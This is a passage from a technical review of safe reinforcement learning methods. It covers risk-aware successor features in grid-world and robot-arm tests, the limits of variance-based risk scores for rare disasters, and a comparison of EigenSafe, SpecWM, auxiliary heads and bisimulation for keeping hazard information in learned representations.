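In a four-room grid world, the agent collected objects whose values changed from task to task. Some cells contained traps, which had a 5 per cent chance of going off at each step. A trap that went off deducted 2 points and ended the episode. Over 128 tasks, the number of failures per task gradually fell for the risk-aware agent and rose slightly for the ordinary one. The risk-aware agent gave up the objects near the traps. At the strongest setting, β = −4, its total reward was about 25 per cent lower than with β = 0.

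A second test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach various targets, some of them inside regions where a failure could occur at random. The penalties were set so that entering these regions was better on average. Each step inside carried an expected failure penalty of 0.105, while each step at the edge carried a penalty of 0.24 because the arm was further from the target. The ordinary agent went in, but the risk-aware agent usually hovered at the edge, even for targets it had not trained on.

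In both experiments, Gimelfarb and colleagues supplied a feature that was 1 when a failure occurred and 0 otherwise, so the method didn't have to discover the hazard. The method also can't measure the spread of a feature that an encoder has dropped.

The formula is also less suitable for very rare disasters than it looks. It approximates entropic utility, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the return and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose a safe route always returns 8, while a risky route returns 10 but has a small chance of losing 100 points. With β = −0.1, the risky route's scores are as follows.

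| Chance of losing 100 points | Average return | Score from the formula | Entropic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.00 | 4.05 | −44.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.99 | 9.94 | −1.6 |

The variance-based formula correctly ranks the risky route below the safer one when the chance of the loss is 1 in 100, but ranks it higher when the chance is 1 in 10,000, even though its exact utility is still lower. The rankings differ because variance shrinks in proportion to the probability of the loss, while the exact utility gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. An agent that stored the whole distribution of returns could calculate the exact utility, but it would need enough examples of the loss to estimate its probability.

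For the robot arm, the researchers trained networks to output a histogram for each feature, because estimating the covariance directly was unreliable. They used the histograms only to calculate means and variances, and treated the features as independent. Assuming independence could matter on a road, where ice and a child are each manageable but much more dangerous together.

### Naming the hazard and finding it in the data

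| Method | Must someone name the hazard? | Must it appear in the data? | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default representation | Yes, through the reward | Yes, with its penalty | Slightly less exploration; harder to reuse when rewards change |
| EigenSafe | Only the failure, not its cause | Yes, including failures | Better balance of reward and safety in the tests |
| SpecWM, temporal kernel | No, but hazards get no priority | Yes | Planning success up by 16 to 28 points |
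| SpecWM, hazard kernel | Yes | Yes | Not tested by Molin and colleagues |
| Auxiliary head | Yes, as a type of object | The object must, but not the accident | Planning success up by 2 to 4.8 points |
| Bisimulation without reward | No, but it may merge hazards | Yes | More robust to changes of background |
| Risk-aware successor features | Yes, as a feature | Yes, often enough to estimate its spread | About 25% less reward at the strongest setting |

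Keeping hazard-relevant features reduces ordinary performance less than one might expect. Only the risk-aware agent lost a large share of its reward, because it avoided rewards near traps, as its designers intended. But most of these tests had either no hazards or frequent ones, so they don't show how much ordinary performance a model would lose by reserving capacity for an event that occurs once in 10,000 frames.

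Specifying a failure requires less foresight than specifying what might cause it. A single label for collisions covers children, boulders and parked lorries, and EigenSafe can learn from the recordings which situations tend to precede a collision. An auxiliary head for pedestrians, by contrast, does nothing to preserve information about boulders.

This advantage reverses when the training data are recordings of careful drivers. EigenSafe would have too few collisions to learn from, and the default representation would assign no penalty to a situation in which nobody had been hurt. An auxiliary head can still learn where pedestrians are, but the planner would need another source of information to predict a collision.
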